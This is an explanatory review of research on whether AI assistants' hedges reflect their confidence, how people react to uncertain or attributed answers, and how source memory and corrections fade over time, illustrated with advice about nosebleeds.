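### Does the model mean its hedges?

Other researchers compare a model's hedges with its own confidence. They call a hedge faithful if the two match, whether or not the answer is right. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured this in four steps. Suppose a model answers, "Pinch the soft part of your nose, probably for ten minutes" (the scores here are invented).

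1. A second AI model splits the answer into claims: that you should pinch the soft part, and that you should do so for ten minutes.
2. The second model scores how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1. Pinching gets 1.0, and the ten minutes get 0.7 because of "probably".
3. The researchers put the question to the first model 20 more times, and the second model checks whether each new answer supports each claim. If all 20 support pinching, the model's confidence in it is 1.0. If 8 support ten minutes and 12 contradict it, its confidence in that is 0.4.
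4. The researchers average the gaps between decisiveness and confidence, here 0 and 0.3, and subtract the average from 1. The answer scores 0.85.

A model's score on a whole set of questions gives equal weight to every level of confidence. Otherwise a model could score well by sounding certain about a lot of easy questions.

Without instructions to express doubt, the 16 models in the study averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost completely certain even when their answers changed from one attempt to the next. With the best of several simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference.

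These scores are worse than they look. If every answer makes one claim, a model that always sounds certain will score about 0.5, because the average distance between 1 and numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.5. A model that always sounds exactly half sure will score about 0.75, though neither model would help a listener decide which answers to doubt.

Models might use hedges consistently but differently from people, so that a model's "perhaps" reliably means 80% even though people hear something lower. Listeners could then learn what the model's hedges mean. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge.

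The models used different hedges at similar levels of confidence. Within a set of questions, the average confidence levels for different hedges typically varied by only 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The confidence behind a given hedge also shifted from one set of questions to another.

Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model. A listener can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but probably very little from whether it says "perhaps" or "probably".

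Training can improve faithfulness a good deal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to attach a confidence score to every sentence, rewarding them when the score matched how consistently they repeated the claim. The models also predicted how well their scores would match, and the training gave extra weight to good answers when this prediction was accurate. Another model then turned the scores into hedges.

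This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a refined version of the faithfulness measure from 0.60 to 0.82, and a Qwen model of the same size from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to make them hedge faithfully. If the refined measure behaves like the original, only the trained models scored higher than a model that always sounds half sure.

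A faithful hedge can still be a poor guide to the truth, because a model may repeat the same mistake 20 times. The trained Llama model's Brier score, which measures how far a model's confidence is from the truth (lower is better), was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by putting every answer at 50%. The Qwen model and GPT-5 both scored 0.19. GPT-5 was also right 69% of the time, compared with 41% for the trained Llama. Someone who wants the right answer may reasonably prefer a model that is usually right, even if it hedges worse than a less accurate one.

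### What people do when an AI says it isn't sure

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges. Some of the same researchers later ran the experiment in which clickable sources helped people reject wrong answers. In the hedging study, the researchers asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw written answers attributed to an invented AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and made small changes. Half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could use links, web searches or anything else they liked.

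In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. The hedges were first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed them at random, so hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willing to use the AI (1–5) |
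|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and significantly increased people's accuracy. Since half of the AI's answers were right, the figures imply that discernment rose from about 28 points to about 46, even though the AI hedged right and wrong answers alike. According to an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people agreeing with fewer wrong answers.

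The most likely reason is that the hedges made people check the answers. People in the first-person group said they had searched the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. When explaining what they did, 13 participants said the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search, and 11 said it had led them to the links.

However, people in the first-person group were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%). Hearing doubts about some answers may have made them warier of every answer, or the group may have happened to include more careful people. If the hedges did make people warier overall, they worked more as a general warning about the AI than as labels on particular answers.

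People with no AI did slightly better than any group that had one. This isn't surprising, because almost all of them searched the web and the AI was wrong half the time. But it means the hedges mostly undid harm caused by the AI's confident errors. If the AI were right more often, there would be less harm to undo, and random hedges would put people off more right answers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, but the evidence for this is mixed. Impersonal hedges didn't significantly change a group's overall agreement or accuracy, yet the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge had the clearer effect on agreement, which fell from 84.7% to 70.9%. With the first-person hedge, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could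 be chance. The one clear difference between the two wordings was that the first-person "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system again.

Hedges should help more when they match the model's confidence than when they are placed at random. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. For all three models, readers were less confident in answers with less certain wording, much as Li and Aral's orange highlighting lowered trust. The researchers then simulated a model that hedges accurately by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

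People in the multiple-choice experiments still didn't choose better answers. They could recognise that an answer was doubtful but mostly lacked the expertise to replace it. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Hedges did improve decisions in the medical experiment, which may well be because participants there could look things up, while those in the multiple-choice experiments were meant to rely on what they knew.

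When an AI only says "I'm not sure", people also have to work out which part of the answer is in doubt. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an on-screen system that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, explains the problem with each and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, participants checked answers more efficiently with it than with ordinary confidence cues. The sample is tiny, but the idea would be easy enough to apply to speech. For example, "I'm sure about pinching your nose, but check how long" gives a listener more to act on than "I'm not sure".

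### How likely is "likely"?

Even a well-placed hedge can go wrong if the listener hears a different probability from the one the assistant had in mind. Organisations that need precision have tried to fix the meanings of such words. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022), a review of research on the subject, sets out three of these scales:

| Organisation | "Likely" | "Unlikely" |
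|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 10–33% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 66–100% | 0–33% |
| NATO | 60–90% | 10–40% |

A 95% chance counts as "likely" on the climate panel's scale but is above the "likely" range on the other two. The public often reads the words differently from the experts who defined them. When researchers ask people to put numbers on such words, groups tend to agree on average ("likely" comes out at around 70%), but individuals differ far more than most people realise. Readings of "not certain" vary especially widely, from 5% to 70%.

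One reason for the disagreement is that people use these words to convey more than probability. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may say "possibly" to soften the news. Patients often recognise this and assume the risk is higher than the word suggests, but a patient who takes it literally will underestimate the danger. An assistant that says "possibly" may have no such motive, but listeners who are used to tactful doctors might still assume it means something more likely.

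Hedges can also draw attention to different outcomes, even when the speaker has the same probability in mind. "It's possible" emphasizes the chance that something will happen, and "it's doubtful" the chance that it won't. Two assistants that give a remedy the same chance of working could therefore leave listeners with quite different impressions of it.

The source of the doubt matters too. Teigen explains that "I am uncertain" suggests a gap in the speaker's knowledge, while "it is uncertain" suggests that the facts themselves are unsettled. In the medical experiment, people's own web searches rose significantly on answers with first-person hedges, while the rise with impersonal hedges was smaller and could be chance. Teigen's distinction might explain this pattern, since it makes sense to look elsewhere if the AI doesn't know, but there is little point if nobody knows.

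People also react to fine differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These effects are far larger than the drop of a few points in the medical experiment, where each hedge opened a full paragraph with links that gave people other reasons to believe the answer. The ranking causes trouble because people treated "pretty sure" and "certain" as very different, while Liu and Cohan found that models' confidence barely differs between such phrases. Listeners who weigh an assistant's exact words are therefore likely to hear differences in confidence that barely exist.

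Teigen notes that several researchers recommend giving a number along with the word, such as "likely, more than a 66% chance". People tend to prefer numbers when listening and words when speaking. Another reason for an AI to give numbers is that GPT-5 mini's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its hedges did on two of the three sets of questions. But a number can sound more scientific than is justified.

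### The price of sounding unsure

Hedges can make a speaker seem less knowledgeable, whether or not what they say is true. In *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words*, Nguyen and Fox Tree (2025) showed 245 students a written chat in which someone explained how fMRI brain scanning works. The researchers changed the chat only by inserting a single word or phrase, such as "kinda" or "absolutely".

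Students rated a professor's knowledge at 3.93 out of 5 when the explanation had no added word, 2.83 when it included "kinda", and 2.75 when it included "sorta". Ratings for teaching assistants fell about as much. Ratings for classmates started lower, at 3.47, and fell less. Words that express certainty, such as "absolutely" and "certainly", didn't make anyone seem more knowledgeable than plain statements did, and "clearly" and "obviously" made people seem much less friendly.

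A drop of more than a point is probably larger than one hedge would cause in ordinary conversation. Each student read the same passage 12 times with only that word changing, so it was hard to miss. "Kinda" is also slang, and it suggests a loose description more than a low probability. If the professor had written that fMRI "probably" works this way, the drop might have been smaller or larger.

The result still suggests why a company might not want its assistant to hedge. Hedging makes a speaker less credible, and a plain statement sounds as knowledgeable as an emphatic one. People in the medical experiment were less willing to use the AI that said "I'm not sure", even though they gave more correct answers with it. A company that judged its assistant by how much people liked using it would notice that reluctance but not the improvement in their answers.

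### Doubt in the voice

Speech can convey doubt through its sound as well as its words. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker are associated with a common prosodic signature* (2021), Goupil and colleagues altered the pitch, loudness and duration of spoken words and asked people how certain or honest the speaker sounded. Listeners relied on much the same pattern of sound for both judgments, so slower speech with a rising pitch made the speaker seem both less certain and less honest. If this holds for synthetic voices, an assistant that tried to be candid by sounding hesitant could seem dishonest.

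People often hesitate because they are struggling to find an answer, so a pause can help listeners judge whether the answer is right. But an assistant may pause because the connection is slow or because it is searching the web. A search will often make the answer more reliable, even though the pause makes it sound less reliable. Designers could instead tie the pace and pitch of the voice to the model's confidence, but the voice would then be only as informative as the estimate of that confidence.

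More often, the words and the voice will conflict. An assistant can say "I'm not sure, but it seems to be ten minutes" in the same smooth, brisk tone it uses to tell the time. Listeners might go by the words, or the fluent delivery might cancel some of the doubt. The experiments on AI hedges described above used written text, so they don't show which happens. In Newman's research on recordings of scientists, which is only loosely comparable, announcing the scientists' credentials didn't make up for poor sound quality. A short hedge may similarly do little to offset fluent delivery.

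Hedges may also help listeners less than readers because listeners have a harder time checking the answer. In the medical experiment, people read "I'm not sure" with links and an open browser in front of them, and many of them checked. Someone who hears the same words while pinching a child's nose to stop a nosebleed is more like Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who could tell that an answer might be wrong but had no better one. Such a listener may still benefit if the sensible response to doubt is to wait or ring a doctor, provided they remember the hedge as well as the advice.

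## Do people remember where they heard a claim?

People often remember a claim after they have forgotten who made it. A parent who asks an assistant about nosebleeds may remember three months later to lean forward, but forget whether that advice came from the health ministry, a lifestyle magazine or a neighbour. Most research on this kind of forgetting has used written words, and little of it involves AI. In the experiments closest to this question, readers forgot most source labels within about ten minutes, then guessed the source from how believable the claim was.

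### How people work out a source

The standard account of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). They use "source" to mean all the conditions under which someone acquired a memory, including who told them, when and where, and whether they heard it or read it. According to the framework, people usually work out where a fact came from using the traces they keep of the occasion. They seldom store a label such as "health ministry" with the fact and look it up later.

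The traces include what people saw or heard, the time and place, how they felt, and any mental work they did. This last trace is why an answer someone worked out feels different from one a friend gave them. If the traces are too faint, people guess the source from general knowledge. For example, they may conclude that they read a remark in a left-wing newspaper because it sounds like something the paper would print.

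In *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel found that people often picked the right source for something even when they said they only knew they had come across it and recollected no details.

Suppose the parent tries in June to work out where the nosebleed advice came from. They remember hearing it, not reading it, which rules out a website or a leaflet. The voice was synthetic, so it wasn't the neighbour's, and they remember standing in the kitchen, where the smart speaker is. From these details they can work out that the assistant gave the advice, but not that it came from the health ministry. For that, they have to remember the words "according to the health ministry". If they have forgotten those words, they may reason that such sensible advice must have come from somewhere official.

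### Two sources in one voice

People should therefore find it unusually hard to trace a claim relayed by an AI back to its original source. Differences between speakers are such useful cues that psychologists use them to set up memory experiments. HED, a standard vocabulary for describing experiments, gives three different speakers as an example of three sources. An assistant relays the ministry's and the magazine's claims in the same voice and in the same kitchen, so only the few words of attribution distinguish them.

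The listener also has to remember two sources, the assistant and the ministry it cited. A parent who remembers only the assistant can't take the ministry's expertise into account. One who remembers only the ministry will overlook the chance that the assistant misreported the advice. One who forgets both remembers only the advice to lean forward for a nosebleed, and has no particular reason to question it.

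This is a prediction from the framework, not an experimental result. Testing it would require only an assistant with several voices. One group of listeners would hear every source in the same voice, and a second group would hear each source in a different voice. A week later, both groups would try to recall which source made each claim. If the framework is right, the second group should do better, although they would also have to remember which voice belonged to which source.

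Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *The AI Memory Gap* that people who search with AI may find it harder to remember later how they got the information. Moving between papers and websites normally leaves distinctive memories, and an AI that extracts the information into a chat window removes those steps. This is also a hypothesis, which their experiment didn't test.

### Separating memory from guessing

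A right answer doesn't prove that someone remembered the source, because people can also infer it from how plausible the claim is. Someone who guesses "health ministry" for all sensible advice will often be right without remembering anything. To separate memory from guessing, psychologists use a multinomial model, which treats each answer as the result of a series of steps and estimates the probability of each step.

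Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, applied such a model to written product claims. Each claim had a label saying that it was an advertisement or that it came from an independent testing institute. Later, people saw the claims again without the labels, mixed with new ones, and said whether they had seen each claim before and where it had come from. In the model, someone looking at an old advertising claim can arrive at the answer "advertisement" in three ways:

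1. They recognise the claim and remember its label.
2. They recognise the claim but have forgotten the label, and guess "advertisement".
3. They don't recognise the claim, guess that they have seen it anyway, and then guess "advertisement" as well.

Let *d* be the probability that someone who recognises a claim also remembers its label, and *a* the probability that they guess "advertisement" if they don't. Among the advertising claims they recognise, the share of correct answers is

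*d* + (1 − *d*) × *a*.

In an invented example, a person remembers 20% of the labels and guesses "advertisement" 70% of the time when they have forgotten. They will be right about 76% of the advertising claims (20% from memory and 56% from guessing), which looks like a good memory. But they will be right about only 44% of the testing institute's claims, because their guesses favor "advertisement". Researchers can estimate *d* and *a* separately by comparing these two scores and by looking at the sources people give for new claims, where they can only guess.

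### Labels that people forget in ten minutes

Bell and colleagues ran two experiments with 122 and 111 students in Düsseldorf. Each student read about 80 claims about invented brands. Some were plausible (a brand of glucose tablets had done well in a standardised test) and others were implausible (only one brand of cornflakes makes breakfast irresistible). The "Advertisement" label was red and the testing institute's was blue. In the second experiment, a third of the claims had no label.

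The students rated how credible each claim was, given its content and source, so they had a reason to look at the label. They then spent about ten minutes memorising strings of digits before a surprise memory test. The model's estimates of the probability of recognising a claim were between 0.74 and 0.83, but memory for the labels was much worse. The table gives *d*, the estimated probability that a student who recognised a claim also remembered its label.

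| Label | Plausible, exp. 1 | Implausible, exp. 1 | Plausible, exp. 2 | Implausible, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Advertisement | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No label | – | – | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In the second experiment, the estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.24. The 0.02 estimate from the first experiment is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.12. Students remembered the trustworthy source somewhat better than the untrustworthy one, but the difference was significant only for implausible claims in the first experiment and only for plausible ones in the second. These results don't support the idea that people will remember a warning about a bad source especially well.

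The bottom row may be the most relevant to voice assistants, which often give no source. Students almost never remembered that a claim had come without one. If the same is true of speech, a listener who notices that an answer has no source will soon be unable to tell it from answers that had one, and may later guess at a source.

Students who had forgotten a claim's label relied heavily on plausibility to guess it. They were more likely to guess "advertisement" for an implausible claim than for a plausible one, although the researchers had assigned the labels at random. Outside the laboratory this is a reasonable way to guess, since advertisements probably make more far-fetched claims than testing institutes. But it means people choose a source to fit their opinion of the claim, when the source was supposed to help them form that opinion. They can therefore attribute a false claim to a respectable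 source because it sounds sensible.

Bell and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study by Fragale and Heath, who showed people urban myths about contaminated food. People who had seen a myth several times, and so presumably believed it more, were more likely to attribute it to *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine, than to the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid.

When people forget where a claim came from, they also guess based on how often they have met each source. In *Coping with high advertising exposure* (2022), Bell, Mieth and Buchner labelled either a quarter or three quarters of the claims as advertising. Students who saw more advertising were more likely to guess "advertisement" when they had forgotten the source. If listeners do the same, someone whose assistant usually quotes official bodies will tend to credit an official body with any claim whose source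 they have forgotten. That guess will usually be right, but it will be wrong when the claim came from a weak source, which is when knowing the source would help most.

The students who saw more advertising also remembered the sources better, although they recognised fewer of the claims. Bell and colleagues think suspicion makes people keep closer track of where claims come from. If they are right, people who trust their assistant might be especially poor at remembering the sources it names.

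People might remember a spoken attribution better or worse than these labels. The students had to take in eighty claims about unknown brands and had no stake in them, so someone who asks one urgent question about a child's nosebleed might remember the source much better. But the students also sat in quiet cubicles, saw coloured labels and waited only ten minutes, which may have made the sources easier to remember than they would be in everyday use.

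### Who had the idea, and who worded it

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people remember what came from an AI. They asked 184 people in the US and UK to come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, people used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They had to paste in the chatbot's text and could only delete from it. The researchers locked the chatbot for the other half.

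About a week later, people saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work. Overall, they were right about the source of the idea 65.8% of the time and about the source of the sentence 72.8% of the time.

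People correctly identified the source of 92.4% of ideas when they had done everything themselves, but only 37.7% when AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. The table shows how often people said that AI had helped with the idea, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Wrote the sentence alone | Wrote the sentence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea | 7.6% | 36.0% |
| Idea from AI | 37.7% | 79.3% |

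Using AI for the idea raised these figures by 30 points in the first column and 43 in the second. Using AI for the sentence raised them by 28 points in the first row and 42 in the second. So the source of the wording affected people's memory of where an idea had come from about as much as the source of the idea itself.

This is probably because people could see the sentence during the test but not the original idea, and inferred the idea's source from the sentence. More than half said that style, such as tone, grammar or length, sometimes helped them decide. Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised a sentence remembered the source of its idea 39% of the time and the source of its wording 62% of the time. When people guessed, they tended to claim the idea as their own and credit the wording to AI.

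These estimates are higher than Bell and colleagues', even after a week, perhaps because people had done the work themselves and could remember doing it. That also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about voice assistants. It involved people's own written work rather than facts they had heard, and nobody had to remember a ministry or magazine that the AI had quoted.

Still, a relayed claim is a similar mixture, because the ministry supplies the content and the assistant supplies the voice and often the wording. Listeners who infer the source of the content from the voice will credit the assistant with advice it only passed on, while those who infer it from plausibility, as Bell and colleagues' students did, may credit an official body. The framework allows for both but doesn't establish which would be more common.

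### Remembering "reportedly"

An attribution can also be a single word, such as "reportedly", which marks a claim as second-hand without naming anyone. English speakers can leave such words out, but in Turkish the ending of a past-tense verb has to show whether the speaker witnessed the event. *Kahvaltı yaptı* means someone had breakfast and the speaker saw it, while *kahvaltı yapmış* means the speaker heard about it, inferred it (say, from dishes on the table) or was surprised by it.

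Earlier research on children gave mixed support for the idea that people who have to mark hearsay every time they describe the past are good at remembering which claims were hearsay. Turkish four-year-olds remembered how they learned new facts better than English-speaking four-year-olds did in a separate study (40% against 24%). Korean also marks hearsay in its grammar, but Korean-speaking children were no better than English speakers at tracking how they knew something.

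Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013), in *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, tested adults. Participants read 30 sentences on a screen for three seconds each, believing that the experiment was about comprehension. Half of the sentences described the event as witnessed and half as second-hand. In English, the witnessed version was a plain statement such as "Mary missed her flight", and the second-hand one added a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". After a five-minute rest, people saw both versions of each sentence and chose the one they had read, or said that the sentence was new. These are the shares of correct choices among the sentences they recognised:

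| Group | Witnessed | Second-hand |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 62% | 66% |
| Turkish speakers | 65% | 42% |
| Turkish speakers who also knew English, tested in Turkish | 67% | 40% |

Turkish speakers remembered second-hand sentences much worse than witnessed ones, while English speakers remembered both about equally well. A second experiment suggests that this difference depended more on the language than on the speakers. When 27 bilinguals took the test in both languages, they got 42% of the second-hand sentences right in Turkish and 68% in English. However, those who had learned English after age 12 got only 57% of the second-hand English sentences right, compared with 74% for those who had learned it earlier.

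Turkish speakers chose the right version of the second-hand sentences less than half the time, which is worse than chance, so they must have leaned towards remembering events as witnessed. They didn't do this with new sentences. The speakers in the first Turkish row wrongly recognised about 11% of new sentences in each form. They seem to have remembered the event but forgotten the ending, which left them with a plain fact.

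Tosun and colleagues suggest that Turkish speakers pay less attention to second-hand reports because they consider them less reliable. In the second experiment, some bilinguals took the Turkish test after the English one, so they presumably expected a memory test. They did better on the witnessed sentences than those who took the Turkish test first (72% against 57%), but not on the second-hand ones (37% against 48%).

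The experiment is weak evidence that people stop noticing an attribution they hear all the time. If they do, an assistant that begins every answer with "according to" would do little to help them remember a week later where a claim came from. But the witnessed ending is just as compulsory and short as the second-hand one, and people remembered it better. The second-hand ending also has several meanings, which may make it harder to remember. Tosun and colleagues note that an English word like "reportedly" is more noticeable than a single syllable, and that they didn't test speech, in which a speaker could stress the ending.

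The English results aren't very encouraging either. If English speakers remembered both versions equally well, Bell and colleagues' formula implies that after only five minutes they remembered which version they had read for about 28% of the sentences and guessed for the rest.

### Remembering a hedged detail

In *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling*, Liu and Fox Tree (2012) had people listen to spontaneous conversation that included precise quantities. Some quantities came with a hedge, some with "like" (as in "like twenty minutes"), and some with neither. When listeners retold the conversation to another person, they were less likely to pass on the hedged quantities than the others. But when they answered questions on their own, they remembered hedged quantities better than those that came with "like".

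So listeners can remember a doubtful detail and still leave it out when they repeat what they heard. That is useful if it stops a doubtful claim from spreading. A parent who heard that you should "probably" pinch the nose for ten minutes might not mention the ten minutes to a friend.

The gain was in memory for the quantity, though, not for the hedge. A parent could remember "ten minutes" in June but forget the "probably" that marked it as uncertain. The comparison was also with "like", so it doesn't show that people remember a hedged detail better than a plainly stated one.

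Hesitation seems to affect memory less than belief. In *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, Fazio and Watson found that disfluencies affected whether people thought a sentence was true, but didn't always help them remember it. The effect on belief may have come from people's reasoning about the speaker rather than from how easily they processed the sentence. An assistant that hesitated on purpose might make listeners doubt an answer at the time without helping them remember the answer or their doubt.

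### Expecting to remember

People are also poor judges of which sources they will remember. In *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) had participants learn whether each household object belonged to a kitchen or a bathroom, and predict how likely they were to remember which. People remember odd pairs, such as shampoo in a kitchen, as well as or better than natural ones, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, but they typically expect to remember the natural pairs better.

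Schaper and Bayen tried to correct this error by having some participants listen to a seven-minute recording before the task, with the text and diagrams on a screen, about how people get these predictions wrong. This reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Some people kept their old belief, and others accepted the explanation but didn't apply it properly to their own predictions. Natural pairs are easier to take in, and people seem to mistake that ease for a sign that they will remember.

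Nosebleed advice and a health ministry are also a natural pair. A listener may feel sure they will remember that the advice came from the ministry, but they would be at least as likely to remember the source if it were a motoring magazine. They might still name the ministry correctly later because it is the obvious guess, but they would name it just as readily if the advice had come from somewhere else.

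People also overestimate their source memory afterwards. At the end of Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, participants' estimates of how many sources they had identified correctly were on average 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for sentences. When an idea and its sentence had come from different sources, participants' confidence about the idea's source averaged about 80 out of 100 and was nearly the same whether they were right or wrong. Listeners this confident have little reason to write down the source's name or save the link while they still remember which source the assistant gave.

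## Do warnings and corrections still work after a delay?

A listener may remember a piece of advice but forget that it came from a lifestyle magazine, and so lose a reason to doubt it. Experiments, mostly with written text, suggest that warnings and corrections lose much of their effect within weeks, and that corrections work for longer when people remember them. There is less evidence that belief in a doubtful claim grows over time, and forgetting the source explains only part of these changes.

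### Persuasion that grows with time

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested whether an army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's team called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. The term now usually refers to a message becoming more persuasive over time after people first discounted it because of its source or a note saying it was false.

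In 1951 Hovland and Weiss gave people messages about topics such as antihistamines and atomic submarines, and varied whether the source named on the page was trustworthy. According to *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), people in this and similar experiments were at first more persuaded by the trustworthy sources. Later that advantage shrank, because the trustworthy sources' messages lost influence while the untrustworthy sources' messages kept theirs or gained a little. Across Hovland and Weiss's four topics, the gain for untrustworthy sources ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations. Each of these gains, taken alone, could be due to chance.

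Hovland and Weiss had expected people to forget the untrustworthy sources, but many could still name them when asked, so they proposed that people gradually stop connecting the source with the message. A parent might remember, if asked, that an assistant had quoted a lifestyle magazine, but not think of the magazine when a child's nose starts to bleed.

Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues later suggested that the message and the reason to doubt it both lose influence over time, but the reason to doubt it does so faster. In 17 experiments, they found the sleeper effect mostly when people learned the reason for doubt after reading the message.

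### How common is the sleeper effect?

Capon and Hulbert reviewed the evidence in 1973 and concluded that the effect was so unreliable that researchers should assume it didn't exist. Others replied that most experiments hadn't tested it fairly. A fair test needs a message that is persuasive on its own and a reason for doubt strong enough to cancel that persuasion at first. Otherwise, there is no lost persuasion to return as the doubt fades. These conditions are hard to arrange. In Greenberg and Miller's radio experiment, parents who learned only at the end that the guest was a teenager were already persuaded.

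Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. The table shows how much people's agreement with a message changed between the first test and another given an average of about 18 days later.

| What people received | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| Message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

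Over time, people who had a reason to doubt the message moved slightly towards it, but so did people who had never received it. Overall, there was no sign of an "absolute" sleeper effect, in which persuasion rises more than opinions would have changed anyway. There was a "relative" sleeper effect, because the gap in persuasiveness between trusted and doubted messages shrank by about 0.29 standard deviations. It shrank mainly because the trusted messages lost influence.

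Agreement with a message rose over time by about 0.25 standard deviations (an absolute sleeper effect) only when people learned of the reason to doubt it afterwards. They also needed a good chance or motive to think about the message, for example because they had read it more than once, it affected them personally or they knew the subject well. When the reason for doubt came first, agreement hardly changed.

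Notes saying that a message was false also produced a larger rise (0.22) than untrustworthy sources did (0.02). But those notes all came after the message, so their timing may explain some of the difference. Untrustworthy sources named at the end produced a rise of 0.09, which could be due to chance.

The effect can therefore occur, as its defenders said, but its critics were right that it isn't general. The exact conditions are less certain. Experiments that repeated the message also tended to use topics that people knew about and had a stake in, so these influences are hard to separate. The typical group had only 27 people. Three quarters of the data sets used written text, and only 8% used audio. The messages averaged about 500 words and argued for an opinion, unlike a one-sentence spoken answer.

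Kumkale and Albarracín also found that messages with a credible source were no more persuasive than messages with no source. They presume that people who weren't told the source assumed it was credible, which could also explain Gaiser and Utz's results.

### Why a familiar claim seems truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The leading explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The effect can occur even when people know the right answer or have been told which statements are false.

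Another explanation for the illusory truth effect resembles the sleeper effect. People may forget that they read a statement in an experiment and assume they learned it somewhere more reliable. If so, the illusory truth effect should grow as they forget where they saw the statement.

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found the opposite. British adults read 64 trivia statements and sorted them by topic. The researchers had chosen statements whose truth people were unsure of, and half were false, such as the claim that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years. Participants then rated 16 of these statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and did so again after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom completed every stage.

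| Time since first reading | Old statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Reading a statement once still made it seem slightly truer a month later, but the effect had shrunk by about four fifths. This is strong evidence that forgetting the source is not the main cause of the illusory truth effect. It is weaker evidence about the sleeper effect, because the statements had no named source. The only source people could forget was the experiment, which had given them no reason to doubt the statements.

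### Source and repetition together

Repetition and a source's credibility seem to affect belief separately. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments with written statements and mock social media posts. People rated statements from credible sources as truer than those from weak sources or no source, and repeated statements as truer than new ones. The two effects added together, so repetition raised belief whether the source was credible or weak.

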